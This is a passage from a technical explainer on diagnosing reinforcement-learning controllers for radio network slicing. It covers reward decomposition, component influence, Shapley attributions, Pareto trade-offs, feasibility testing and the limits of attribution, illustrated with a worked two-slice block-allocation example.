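| 2 | latency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | headroom bonus | +16 | +8 | +8 |
| 2 | throughput | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | latency | 0 | −8 | +8 |
| 3 | throughput | −6 | 0 | −6 |

In both histories, 70 blocks score 2 points more than 50, so the total can't distinguish the two histories, but the component behind the +8 can. The last 20 blocks earn those points for preventing a shortage in History 3 and for idle capacity in History 2. A person still has to judge whether rewarding idle capacity is a mistake, because some operators might want such a reserve even if it leaves B worse off.

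History 1 gives the same split as History 3, +8 for latency and −6 for throughput, because the controller computes its values from the stale reading of 25. With the real queue of 5, the latency difference would be 0 and 50 blocks would score 6 points higher.

Comparing the predictions with the rewards that followed would not expose the fault either. For 70 blocks, the controller predicted no latency penalty and a throughput penalty of 6, and both predictions were correct. Only the prediction for 50 blocks was wrong, and the controller did not try that allocation. A reading that is too low is easier to catch. If A's sensor had frozen at 10 while the real queue grew to 25, the controller would have given A 40 blocks and predicted no shortage, but A would have been 30 blocks short, a penalty of 12. But this discrepancy appears only if the logged reward comes from a measurement other than the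 frozen sensor.

Some rewards have a dozen components, and a dozen differences are hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts:

- The positive part is the smallest set of favourable components that together outweigh all the unfavourable ones.
- The negative part shows why the positive part needs all its members. It is the smallest set of unfavourable components that would outweigh the positive part without its smallest member.

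Suppose a more elaborate slice controller has differences of +5 for latency, +4 for energy, +1 for fairness, −6 for throughput, −1 for switching and −0.5 for signalling. The unfavourable differences add up to 7.5. Latency alone cannot outweigh them, but latency and energy together reach 9, so they form the positive part. Without energy, the positive part would fall to 5. Throughput alone outweighs that, so it forms the negative part. The engineer reads three components instead of six, and the preference would stand even if fairness, the one omitted favourable component, were zero.

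Differences are also more informative than the reward formula. Septon and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent that earned 1 point for eating an ordinary pill and between 20 and 160 for eating a ghost it had made edible. The agent still concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them.

An engineer can also discover that a minor reward term governs the decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this in Lunar Lander, the simulated moon landing, whose reward includes shaping rewards, which are extra reward for intermediate progress such as slowing down. They compared firing the main engine with doing nothing when the lander was near the landing pad. The minimal explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad, though one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. Other decisions showed the same pattern.

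One form of shaping reward should never dominate in this way. If the shaping reward at each step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state, the terms cancel from one step to the next. Provided that Φ is bounded and is zero where an episode ends, the discounted sum from state s is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so the shaping component is the same for every action. A large difference between actions therefore means either that the shaping reward lacks this form, and so may change which policy is best, or that the value estimates are inaccurate.

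How designers divide the reward also matters. Value-decomposition networks divide a value among agents rather than among reward components. Salehi, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritized Value-Decomposition Network for Explainable AI-Enabled Network Slicing*, use one to show how each slice contributes to the value of the whole network. *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* also relies on a value-decomposition network. Dividing the value in the example by slice would give +8 for A and −6 for B in both History 2 and History 3, because latency and the headroom bonus both belong to A. The two histories would also look the same if designers recorded latency and the headroom bonus as a single component called "service quality in A".

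### SAC-D and the influence of a component

Comparing pairs of actions is awkward when a controller sets several continuous quantities at once. Many such controllers use an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy network (the actor) using a value network (the critic). MacGlashan and colleagues adapted one of these algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), into SAC-D. Its critic has one output for each reward component and one more for the bonus SAC gives for varied actions. The weighted sum of these outputs is then used to train the policy, as in SAC.

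SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor tends to exploit errors that make an action look too good. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the total too low. Suppose the first critic predicts −2 for latency and −6 for throughput, a total of −8, and the second predicts −4 and −3, a total of −7. The separate minimums, −4 and −6, add up to −10, which is lower than either critic's total. SAC-D corrects this by finding the critic with the lower total, here the first, and using all its component values.

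MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms on eight simulated control tasks. The version with separate minimums did clearly worse than SAC. The corrected version usually matched SAC, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely ended early, and the few that did caused very large value errors. Adding CAGrad, which reduces the weight of components whose large errors would disrupt learning, raised overall performance slightly above SAC's. However, it slowed training on one walking task from 142 steps per second to 26.

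To measure how much a component affects a decision, one could remove it from the reward, train a new policy and see how far the action moves. MacGlashan and colleagues replace this expensive procedure with an approximation, the influence of component i:

Iᵢ(s) = λ ‖∇ₐQ(s, ā) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖.

Here ā is the policy's action, Q₋ᵢ is the weighted sum without component i, and λ is a step size. Each gradient ∇ₐ points in the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the value fastest. A component's share is its influence divided by the sum of all influences.

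They illustrate the measure with three reward components and a two-dimensional action. Component 2 has high influence because without it the policy would move towards the action that maximizes component 1. Component 1 has low influence because component 2 outweighs it. Component 3 contributes a large value but also has low influence, because that value is almost the same for every action.

The formula captures the third case better than the other two. Since Q₋ᵢ is Q minus wᵢQᵢ, the influence reduces to λ‖wᵢ∇ₐQᵢ(s, ā)‖, which measures how steeply the component's value changes at the chosen action. If that action lies exactly at a peak of the total value, away from any limit, the components' weighted gradients cancel. With component 3 flat, components 1 and 2 then have equal influence, even if removing component 2 would move the best action much further. In the illustration, the action is only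 near the peak, so their influences can differ.

History 3 shows the same weakness. Just below 70 blocks, one more block for A changes the latency value by 0.4 and the throughput value by 0.3, so their shares of the influence are 57 and 43 per cent. But removing the latency penalty would move the best allocation by at least 20 blocks, and removing the throughput penalty would not move it at all. Influence only measures how sensitive each component is to the action, so finding which components decide between specific actions requires comparing those actions directly.

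Even so, it can be useful to track how each component's influence changes over time. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot crossing difficult ground is rewarded for moving forward and penalised for falling. In one test run, forward progress dominated the decisions except when the robot was close to falling into a pit and, later, when it could no longer advance and the policy kept it standing. In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty lost influence during training, while several shaping rewards kept a large share. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen.

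### Faults that component values revealed

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared each component's predicted value with the return the agent later received. In Lunar Lander, most predictions matched well, but the landing prediction stayed flat at the end of an episode while the actual return rose. The simulator pays the landing reward only after the craft has stood still for many steps. The observation doesn't change during this wait, so the critic's input didn't indicate how soon the reward would arrive.

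Every reading was correct, but the observation did not include the time since the craft stopped moving. New value models were trained with this feature on 2,000 recorded runs of the same policy. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between prediction and return rose from 0.52 to almost 1. This is strong evidence that the missing feature caused the bad predictions. It does not show that the craft would land better, because the policy stayed the same.

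Another fault was that the predicted value of the crash penalty wavered around zero once the agent had learned to land, even though a penalty can never have a positive value. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training target at zero and penalised positive predictions, which made the values easier to interpret but did not help the agent learn better. The wavering was most pronounced when they cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, so it may be milder under ordinary conditions.

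In a more serious case, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their HRA agent predicted large positive values for penalties such as the one for high speed. They traced the error to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights, which had produced small positive values early in training. Each update then built on the previous error. Such an error can go unnoticed when the components are added into a single total. Checking the sign of every component takes almost no effort and does not require knowing the correct values.

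In the walking robot, the problem was instead that the penalty for falling suppressed exploration. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so early in training this penalty had much more influence than the reward for progress, and the predicted value of progress was close to zero. This suggested that the agent was learning to stand still to avoid falling.

To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues set the weight of the falling penalty to 0.01 and raised it gradually towards its normal value of 1 over about a million training updates. Across ten runs, agents trained this way made more forward progress during the first 200,000 updates than agents trained with a constant weight. Because the researchers changed only the suspected component, the result supports the diagnosis much better than the influence chart alone. It also shows that a component that belongs in the final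 reward can still be harmful at the start of training.

### Attributing each component's value to features

A component value depends on the observation, so engineers can compute feature attributions for it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) did this for a simple strategy game as part of a user study. The agent had a separate value network for each of six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The researchers altered one property of an object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30 per cent, and recorded how each component's value changed. They scaled the resulting maps by the largest effect for each reward type and kind of change, so equally bright areas in two maps can represent very different numbers of points.

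*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used gradients to examine an agent with two value channels in the submarine game Seaquest. One channel responded mostly to refilling oxygen, and the other to sharks and the places where they tend to appear. A single map covering both channels would have mixed these responses.

Shapley values have a linearity property, listed by Beechey and colleagues, so the weighted attributions for the reward components sum to the attributions for the total value, as long as they all use the same background set. This also holds for the difference in value between two actions. The table applies it to the preference for 70 blocks over 50, relative to the quiet state.

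| History | Component | Base value | q_A | q_B | Difference at the logged input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | headroom bonus | +8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| 2 | throughput | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | latency | 0 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| 3 | throughput | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

In History 3, the +8 comes entirely from A's long queue. In History 2, the bonus already favours 70 blocks in the quiet state, and neither reading changes that preference. History 1 has the same figures as History 3, but here the engineer can use them to decide what to check. The case for 70 blocks depends entirely on the reading of 25, so a replay test should begin with that reading.

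Value attributions explain the critic's predictions rather than the controller's behaviour, a limit that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) also stresses. Attributing the difference in value between two actions helps, because a reading that raises both values equally cancels out. These attributions still describe the critic's estimates, which may be wrong.

Linearity also lets an engineer split a value by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, trained agents to predict each of the next 40 rewards separately, and the sum of all later rewards. In the game Breakout, the ball mattered most for the next reward, while the remaining bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. In a network, a similar split could show whether a controller is holding spare capacity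 for the next second or for a surge in demand an hour away.

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide values by both reward component and time, without retraining the controller. A language model rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns each component, and a simulator then simulates what follows a given action. They tested this on a controller that uses two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. SHAP values showed that the error in the second tank's level had the most effect on the first pump, and the error in the first tank's level had the most effect on the second pump. The divided values showed that the controller first reduced the error in the second tank and only later reduced both. These values describe the reward the policy would receive in the simulator, whereas a critic's outputs are the estimates used to train the policy. If the two disagree,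 either the critic or the simulator is wrong.

### Where reward decomposition stops working

The method works only if the reward is a sum. If designers multiply throughput by fairness, the result can't be split into a part for each. The scheduler for massive MIMO antennas has an additive reward, so comparing the component values of a full and a partial allocation in the same state would show whether the fairness term still affected the choice.

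The system also has to record each component. MacGlashan and colleagues had to modify their simulators, which computed the components but returned only the total. For a controller already in operation, an engineer could start logging the components and fit new value models, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the landing reward. But logs contain few examples of actions that the policy avoids, so the estimates for those actions would be less reliable. An engineer cannot recover the components from a critic trained only on the total reward, because many sets of components add up to the same total.

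Component estimates can mislead even if the policy is good. The agent in the strategy game almost never attacked its own side, yet its values predicted heavy penalties for friendly damage when it attacked an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the SARSA algorithm, which learns the value of a policy that still makes random moves, including attacks on its own side. An engineer who took these values literally might look for a danger that disappeared once the random moves stopped.

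The component values are also specific to the current policy. In the one-step example, an engineer can test a smaller headroom bonus by reweighting these values. But when allocations affect later queues, retraining with new weights would lead to a new policy, which would collect different amounts of every component. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, reweighting the old values does not predict what the retrained policy would achieve.

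Splitting the value by component can't show a penalty that the designers forgot to include. Suppose the reward neither rewards nor penalizes idle blocks, and both queues are at 10. Comparing 70 blocks for A with an even split then gives a difference of 0 for both latency and throughput. When a decision looks wasteful, a row of zeros is a useful warning that the reward doesn't distinguish it from the sensible one, but someone who knows the network still has to identify what is missing.

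## Recognising a real conflict between objectives

In History 3, giving A 70 blocks instead of 50 gains 8 points for latency and loses 6 for throughput. This shows a trade-off between these two allocations, as the controller values them. Another allocation might still serve both slices, or the controller's values might be wrong. Whether the objectives really conflict depends on what the network can do.

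Whether these objectives conflict can depend on load, but researchers often treat the conflict as given. *Agentic Quantum Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Slicing* (2026), for example, describes a fundamental trade-off between protecting low-latency traffic and maximising broadband throughput over shared radio resources. This is reasonable as a general statement, though the same network may have plenty of resource blocks for both when traffic is light. After an incident, an engineer needs to know whether it had enough at the time.

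### Missed targets and trade-offs

Some objectives are targets, such as a latency below 1 millisecond. Targets conflict if no feasible action meets all of them. In the slice example, both slices can have what they need exactly when

q_A + q_B ≤ 35, q_A ≤ 25 and q_B ≤ 30.

The condition on the sum comes from the total of 100 blocks, and the other two come from the limit of 70 blocks per slice. In History 3 the queues add up to 45, which is 10 too many. Each unit of queue needs two blocks, so the network is 20 blocks short.

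Other objectives, such as keeping latency as low as possible, have no target. Pareto optimality is the relevant idea for these. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) call a policy optimal, or non-dominated, if it cannot improve one objective without worsening another. The trade-offs that such policies achieve form the Pareto front.

The same definition applies to a single allocation. In History 1, moving 20 blocks from A to B would end B's shortage and still leave A with 20 more than it needs, so the shortage was avoidable. In History 3, every division that gives A between 50 and 70 blocks is Pareto optimal. The two slices' shortages add up to 20 blocks throughout this range, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

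Objectives can trade off even when every target can be met. In *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026) simulated a sudden rise in latency on a network with three slices. Their controller, AE-MAPPO, responded by moving resource blocks and transmission power to the low-latency slice.

| | Low-latency slice | Broadband slice | Slice for many small devices |
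|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blocks | 30% → 55% | 50% → 30% | 15% → 15% |
| Share of power | 25% → 42% | 45% → 30% | 20% → 18% |
| Latency | 1.15 → 0.98 ms | 12 → 18 ms | 95 → 97 ms |
| Latency target | 1 ms | 30 ms | 1,000 ms |

Broadband latency rose by half, but all three slices ended within their latency targets, so those targets were compatible. It is less clear whether the broadband slice also met its throughput target of 1 gigabit per second, because Fatehi and colleagues mention reduced video quality but don't give the throughput. By their formula for the radio link, the new shares would carry 33 to 40 per cent less data if the channel stayed the same. Whether that was still enough to meet the target depends on the throughput before the change.

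A smaller cut to broadband might also have been enough. Before the change, 5 per cent of the blocks and 10 per cent of the power were idle. Afterwards, all the blocks were in use, but 10 per cent of the power was still idle.

This is a single simulated incident, explained by attention weights, which are numbers inside the neural network that control how much it uses each input. The weights, 0.89 for an overflowing buffer in the low-latency slice and 0.76 for interference from broadband, indicate what the policy relied on when it made the change. Repeating the spike with broadband's share held fixed would show whether the change was necessary.

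### Attributions of opposite sign

The ordinary policy gives A more blocks when A's queue grows and fewer when B's does. Relative to the quiet state, the two queues' attributions therefore have opposite signs whenever both queues exceed 10, even if there are enough blocks for every slice. So the opposite signs in History 3, +30 for A's queue and −10 for B's, don't by themselves show a conflict between the slices. The attributions below again leave out the limits.

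| Queues (A, B) | Attributions (A, B) | Blocks needed (A, B) | Total needed | Can both be served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 20 | +30, −10 | 70, 50 | 120 | no |
| 15, 15 | +10, −5 | 50, 40 | 90 | yes |
| 5, 20 | −10, −10 | 30, 50 | 80 | yes |
| 8, 30 | −4, −20 | 36, 70 | 106 | no |

Opposite signs in the attributions are neither sufficient nor necessary for a conflict. With queues of 15 and 15, the signs are opposite, but the policy gives A 55 blocks and B 45, which is 5 more than each slice needs. With queues of 8 and 30, both attributions are negative, yet the network is 6 blocks short.

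The size of the attributions also doesn't show whether the conflict is real, because the policy's formula does not contain the network's capacity. If the operator adds 20 blocks and leaves the policy unchanged, then with queues of 25 and 20 the policy still requests 70 blocks for A and the attributions are still +30 and −10, but B now gets the 50 blocks it needs.

A negative attribution may have nothing to do with a competing slice. In *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing*, Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy (2023) trained one agent for each of three slices that shared 100 blocks. Early in training, the agent for the low-latency slice requested about 7 blocks, compared with an average of 8.6. Signal quality contributed −4.32 blocks, and the other two features contributed +1.84 and +0.87. The agent was giving too few blocks to users with a weak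 signal.

Later in training, all three contributions were positive. The agent could observe the other slices' allocations only through the capacity they left over, and that feature's contribution was positive in both charts. The slices shared the same blocks throughout, but the earlier mixed signs came from the agent's response to signal quality.

### Checking whether all targets can be met

In the slice example, an engineer only has to add up the needs. A real network also has limits on power and computing, and its data rates depend on the radio channel. An optimisation solver can handle these together. The problem that Fatehi and colleagues set for their controller shows what the solver would need:

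- The slices together use no more than the available power, blocks and computing capacity.
- Each slice meets its latency target with at least the required probability.
- Each slice reaches its target throughput.

To test feasibility, the engineer ignores the reward and checks whether any allocation satisfies every condition. A network operator could run this test on each logged decision, much as the admission study described earlier checked whether the network could have accommodated the requests its controller rejected.

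The solver gives more information than a plain "no" if it lets each slice fall short by some amount and minimises the total shortfall. For History 3, the smallest total is 20 blocks. The engineer can then relax one limit at a time to see which causes the shortfall. In History 3, adding 20 blocks to the network removes the shortfall, but raising the limit of 70 per slice does not reduce it.

Solving for each objective alone shows the best level it can reach. In History 3, the controller can give either slice all the blocks it needs by ignoring the other, but it cannot do this for both at once. If the queues were 28 and 5, A would need 76 blocks and B 20. The total of 96 would fit, but the limit would leave A 6 blocks short even if B did not exist, so A would miss its target without any conflict between the slices.

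When no solver is available, the engineer can train a separate controller for each objective. If a controller meets its target, that target is attainable. If it fails, the target may be impossible or the training may have been inadequate, so a failure is weaker evidence than a solver's result.

Testing one decision at a time can also mistake a shortage created by earlier decisions for an unavoidable conflict. If a controller gave A too few blocks while B had blocks to spare, A's queue may have grown until no division could serve both slices. Solving for the whole period with the recorded traffic avoids this mistake. If even that solution misses a target, the conflict was unavoidable. A solution that meets every target doesn't prove that the controller could have met them too, because the solver used traffic data that wasn't available when the controller made its decisions.

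All of these tests need the real state of the system. With the stale reading from History 1, a solver would find that the slices need 120 blocks, when they need only 80.

### Sweeping the weights

In a weight sweep, engineers train or solve for a controller under each of several sets of reward weights and plot the results. If one objective improves only as another worsens, the points form a trade-off curve. Operators already use reward weights to express priorities. *REAL* (2025) adds up weighted rewards for three slices and suggests a much larger weight for low-latency traffic if that traffic's requirements must never be violated. When capacity is short, a larger weight can protect that slice, but only by worsening service for the others.

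The weights may have less effect than expected. In History 3, any weights that make a shortage in A worse than one in B give A 70 blocks. Raising A's penalty from 0.4 to 4 changes nothing. If B's penalty is larger, A gets 50. A sweep over the weights therefore returns only the two ends of the curve, except at exactly equal weights, where every division from 50 to 70 blocks for A scores the same. With queues of 15 and 15, the weights make no difference because anything from 50 to 60 blocks for A leaves nobody short.

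This makes a result from *SymbXRL* hard to interpret. The paper compared two controllers for the same three kinds of slice, one with reward weights favouring broadband and the other with weights favouring low-latency traffic. The second did not serve the low-latency slice significantly better than the first. The paper concludes that adjusting the weights alone is not enough to tune a controller.

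The weights affected the allocations. The controller that favoured broadband kept that slice's blocks within the same high range about 93 per cent of the time, while the other varied them much more. Both controllers still kept the low-latency buffer short, so there may have been little left for the weights to improve. Two weight settings are too few to distinguish this explanation from poor training or from weights that were too close together, but a wider sweep combined with a feasibility test could do so.

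A weighted sum can also miss a compromise that exists. Suppose that sharing the shortage in History 3 costs some extra signalling, so that the even compromise leaves each slice 12 blocks short instead of 10. The only other options leave one slice 20 blocks short and the other fully served. The compromise is Pareto optimal, because neither alternative is better for both slices. Now let the weight be w for A's shortage and 1 − w for B's:

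- Serving A fully costs 20(1 − w).
- Serving B fully costs 20w.
- The compromise costs 12w + 12(1 − w) = 12.

The lower of the two extremes' weighted sums is never more than 10, so no choice of w selects the compromise. The Pareto front is non-convex here because the compromise lies on the worse side of the straight line between the extremes. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains geometrically that if the whole front bends this way, weighted sums find only its ends.

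Shah and Jeewa tested this on a grid where a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or travel further for a larger one. The front has ten points, but a learning algorithm with 11 different sets of weights found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the most distant one. Its hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the range of outcomes the solutions cover, was still 97 per cent of the maximum, so that score alone would not have shown that eight of the ten trade-offs were missing.

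Chebyshev scalarisation, an alternative to the weighted sum, minimises the largest weighted distance from the ideal point, where every objective is at its best attainable level. With equal weights, it would choose the compromise of 12 and 12, because the worst shortage under either alternative is 20. In the submarine task, however, it found only three of the ten points. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps many trade-offs at once instead of combining the objectives, found nine. In a larger task with three objectives, the weighted sum found more solutions than Chebyshev scalarisation. Pareto Q-learning could not run there because its tables would have become too large.

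*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks, had better results with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule, which was the most robust method on highly non-convex fronts. The rule needs the ideal point, which the benchmark estimates during training, but an engineer who has solved for each objective alone already has it. Because the rule takes a maximum instead of a sum, the component values no longer add up to what the policy maximises. Non-linear rules like this one can also be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several failed attempts to use them in PPO, a widely used training algorithm, although in theory they could reach the missing compromises.

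The gap in the curve matters less when a controller can alternate between the objectives. If it serves A fully half the time and B fully the other half, each slice is 10 blocks short on average, compared with 12 under the compromise. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the general result that the attainable values form a convex set when all stationary policies are allowed. In principle, a weight sweep can then reach the whole front. This only helps if averages are what matter, and a customer may prefer being 12 blocks short all the time to being 20 short half the time.

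### Reweighting a policy that already exists

A sweep needs a new policy for every set of weights. Reweighting the current policy's component values is not a substitute, because the reweighted values still describe the current policy.

Suppose the situation in History 3 lasts for two steps, without discounting, and the designers change the penalties to 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. The old policy gives A 70 blocks at both steps, which now scores −16 in total. The component values for giving A 50 blocks assume a return to the old policy at the second step, so their reweighted total is −6 − 8 = −14. A new policy could give A 50 blocks at both steps and score −12. The reweighted values correctly show that a change is worthwhile, but they put the improvement at 2 when it could be 4.

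*CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) avoids training a separate policy for every set of weights by giving the policy the weights as an extra input and varying them during training. Each slice has its own agent, whose weights balance violations of its service targets against the number of blocks it requests. In the paper's tests, a larger weight on the service targets reduced violations but generally took more blocks. The resulting curves show this trade-off for each slice separately, so another calculation is needed to check whether the network has enough blocks for all the slices at once.

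### Conflicting gradients

Some conflicts arise only in training. Each objective has a gradient with respect to the policy's weights, which is the direction of change that would improve that objective fastest. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two slices, they conflict when

g_A · g_B < 0.

When the gradients of two objectives have a negative dot product, a small step that follows one gradient makes the other objective worse. This conflict holds at the policy's current weights, and a different policy might serve both objectives.

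Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, c, and always gives A that many blocks. Half the time the queues are 25 and 10, so A needs 70 blocks and B needs 30. The rest of the time they are 5 and 30, and the needs are reversed. For any c between 30 and 70, the average reward is

½[−0.4(70 − c)] + ½[−0.3(c − 30)].

Raising c by one block improves the part for A by 0.2 and worsens the part for B by 0.15. The gradients conflict at every value of c, even though the network has enough blocks in both situations. The ordinary policy reads the queues and fully serves both slices every time, so the conflict comes from using a policy that cannot respond to demand.

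A real shortage also produces opposing gradients, so the gradients alone cannot show whether all the targets are attainable. If a solver finds that they are, the next things to check are the policy's inputs, the size of its network and the training method. The timing of a penalty can also matter, as it did when MacGlashan and colleagues phased in a walking robot's penalty for falling.

### Requests that exceed capacity

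In systems with several controllers, "conflict" can also mean that the controllers together request more of a shared resource than is available. *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* uses the word this way. Three slices share a server with a computing budget of 40 billion cycles per second. If their requests exceed the budget, the simulator rejects them all and gives the slices default shares of 15, 15 and 10 billion.

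Excessive requests do not prove that the needs are incompatible, because two controllers could each request 60 blocks when they need only 45. In the study, agents that exchanged messages during training reached an average latency below 30 milliseconds, while agents without communication stayed above 60. Both groups used the same server, so more than half of the latency without communication was avoidable. The paper's method, X-CODE, trained on recorded data and needed no messages in operation. It made no excessive requests in the test episodes, and its latencies were similar to the communicating agents'. The study minimises latency instead of setting a target for it, so these results do not show whether the budget would satisfy every customer.

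The study also computed SHAP values for the shared value estimate. The largest contributions came from the first and third slices, mainly from the difference between their default and most recent computing allocations, followed by their traffic. The second slice's traffic was the most important feature only within that slice's own part of the estimate. This may mean that the first and third slices were competing with each other.

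The structure of the estimate does not support that conclusion. The estimate sums one term per slice, and each term depends only on that slice's own readings and action. With the marginal method, a reading's attribution therefore comes entirely from its own slice's term. Such a sum cannot represent a shortage that appears only when two slices are busy together. In the running example, there is no penalty for a long queue in A or B alone, but there is a 6-point penalty when both queues are long. An estimate that adds a term for A to a term for B and fits the two single-queue cases must predict no penalty when both queues are long.

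*CoSlice* gives another example of requests that are hard to interpret. In one set of 100 measurements, the three slices requested an average of 103.6 per cent of the available blocks but received only 95.9 per cent. The system scales requests down only when their total exceeds the budget, so some blocks must have gone unused at some steps. The slice for small devices requested 29 per cent and had material violations in 16 per cent of the measurements, but no severe ones. The low-latency slice requested 39 per cent and had material violations in 51 per cent. The averages suggest pressure on capacity, but we would have to check the slices' needs at each step to find out how often they could not all have been served.

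Comparing controllers on the same traffic can partly show whether a conflict is real. With six slices, Wang and colleagues reduced the average violation by 37.9 per cent compared with the best alternative, so some of that alternative's violations were avoidable on the same network. However, the video and gaming slices did worse than under some of the alternatives, so part of the improvement may have come from moving the shortage to them.

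Controllers that adjust different settings can also undo each other's work, for instance if one raises a cell's power and causes interference in a neighbouring cell. *Context Graph* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording such a link between a decision and a later problem as a candidate at first. The system then uses a model of the radio network to estimate what would have happened without the decision, and marks the link as causal if the estimate differs enough from what actually happened. If, in that estimate, the problem disappears and both controllers still meet their targets, the fault lies in their coordination and the operator does not have to choose between the objectives.

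## What attribution cannot settle, and the tests that can

Histories 1 and 3 have the same attributions, +30 for A's queue and −10 for B's before the limits, but they need different repairs. A better attribution method would not help an engineer tell them apart.

### Identical attributions, different causes

A behaviour attribution is a function of three things,

φ = Φ(f, x, D),

where f is the policy, x the logged input and D the background set. Histories 1 and 3 agree in all three, so they also agree in φ. Any rule that infers the cause from φ alone gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one. It makes no difference whether Φ uses Shapley values, gradients or perturbations. Outcome attributions do separate the two histories, but only because their calculation also uses the real queues.

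The designers' aims, like the true state, are missing from f, x and D. Suppose that in History 3 the operator's true penalty for each block B lacks is 0.5, but the designers wrote 0.3 by mistake. Training used 0.3, so the policy, the log and the attributions are the same as before. But under the operator's values, giving A 70 blocks has a penalty of 20 × 0.5 = 10, while an even split has a penalty of only 20 × 0.4 = 8, so History 3 now contains a reward fault as well as a shortage.

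The attributions also leave out the feasible set, which is all the allocations the network could have made. Adding 20 blocks to the network would therefore end the shortage in History 3 without changing the attributions.

In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) make a related point with two imaginary agents, one rewarded for catching balls and the other for avoiding them. In the same situation both move right, the first perhaps to catch the middle ball and the second perhaps to get away from the left one. Yang and colleagues argue that a method which looks for the features needed to reproduce the action would give both moves the same explanation.

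This is certain only if the two policies also respond alike to the altered inputs that the method tries. Agents trained on opposite rewards would probably react differently if one ball disappeared, and an attribution could reveal that. The argument about Histories 1 and 3 doesn't have this gap, because both histories involve the same policy.

Yang and colleagues propose looking for the features needed to preserve the reward instead of the action. Their method hides parts of the image, lets the policy act on what remains, and keeps the parts needed to earn the same reward. This adds information that the policy doesn't contain, but that information is the reward the designers wrote, so the method would not reveal that B matters more to the operator than its weight in the reward implies.

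A variable that the controller never observes receives no attribution. Suppose A's users move to the edge of the cell, where each block carries less data. A now needs more blocks to clear the same queue, but signal quality is not an input. The attributions still add up to the whole difference between the base value and the request, so they leave no remainder that would reveal the missing variable. In the moon-landing task, the researchers used a comparison of predicted values with the returns that followed, rather than attributions, to find the missing time feature.

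### Different rewards, the same policy

An engineer who suspects that the reward is misspecified might try to infer it from the policy it produced. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves how much of the reward this can recover, assuming a finite number of states and actions, an agent that observes the full state, and unlimited data. Because the proof already assumes unlimited data, collecting more observations would not remove the uncertainty that remains.

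Their results depend on what the engineer can observe:

| What the engineer knows | Changes to the reward that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| an optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the best actions | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| a policy that takes worse actions with exponentially lower probability | potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing an action's expected reward |
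| the exact value of every action | moving reward between possible next states without changing an action's expected reward |

Potential shaping adds the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), discussed earlier, to the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. A policy that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how seriously the policy treats it.

In the slice example, raising A's penalty from 0.4 to 4 does not change the best allocations, so nobody could tell the two penalties apart even by seeing every decision the best policy would make.

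Attributions cannot recover information about the reward that the policy doesn't contain. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object, such as a policy, is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. SHAP values are computed from the policy and a background set, so two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same SHAP values on the same background.

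This ambiguity may do no harm until conditions change. Suppose the reward includes a headroom bonus of 0.2 per spare block in A, and the slices together always need at least 100 blocks. Giving A a block beyond its needs then adds 0.2 to the reward but subtracts 0.3 by taking a block that B needs, so the best policy is the same with or without the bonus. But on a quieter network, the bonus makes it best to give A all the spare capacity. With both queues at 10, A would get 70 blocks when it needs 40.

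Retraining the controller on lighter traffic with the same reward could therefore expose a bonus that had no effect under heavy traffic. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several environments to narrow down the possible rewards. They also prove that if the data don't determine how reward is divided between next states, the learned reward can take almost any value wherever a new environment responds differently to an action.

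### What the impossibility theorems prove

Besides the problem that the policy doesn't contain the cause, attributions can be a poor guide to the policy itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

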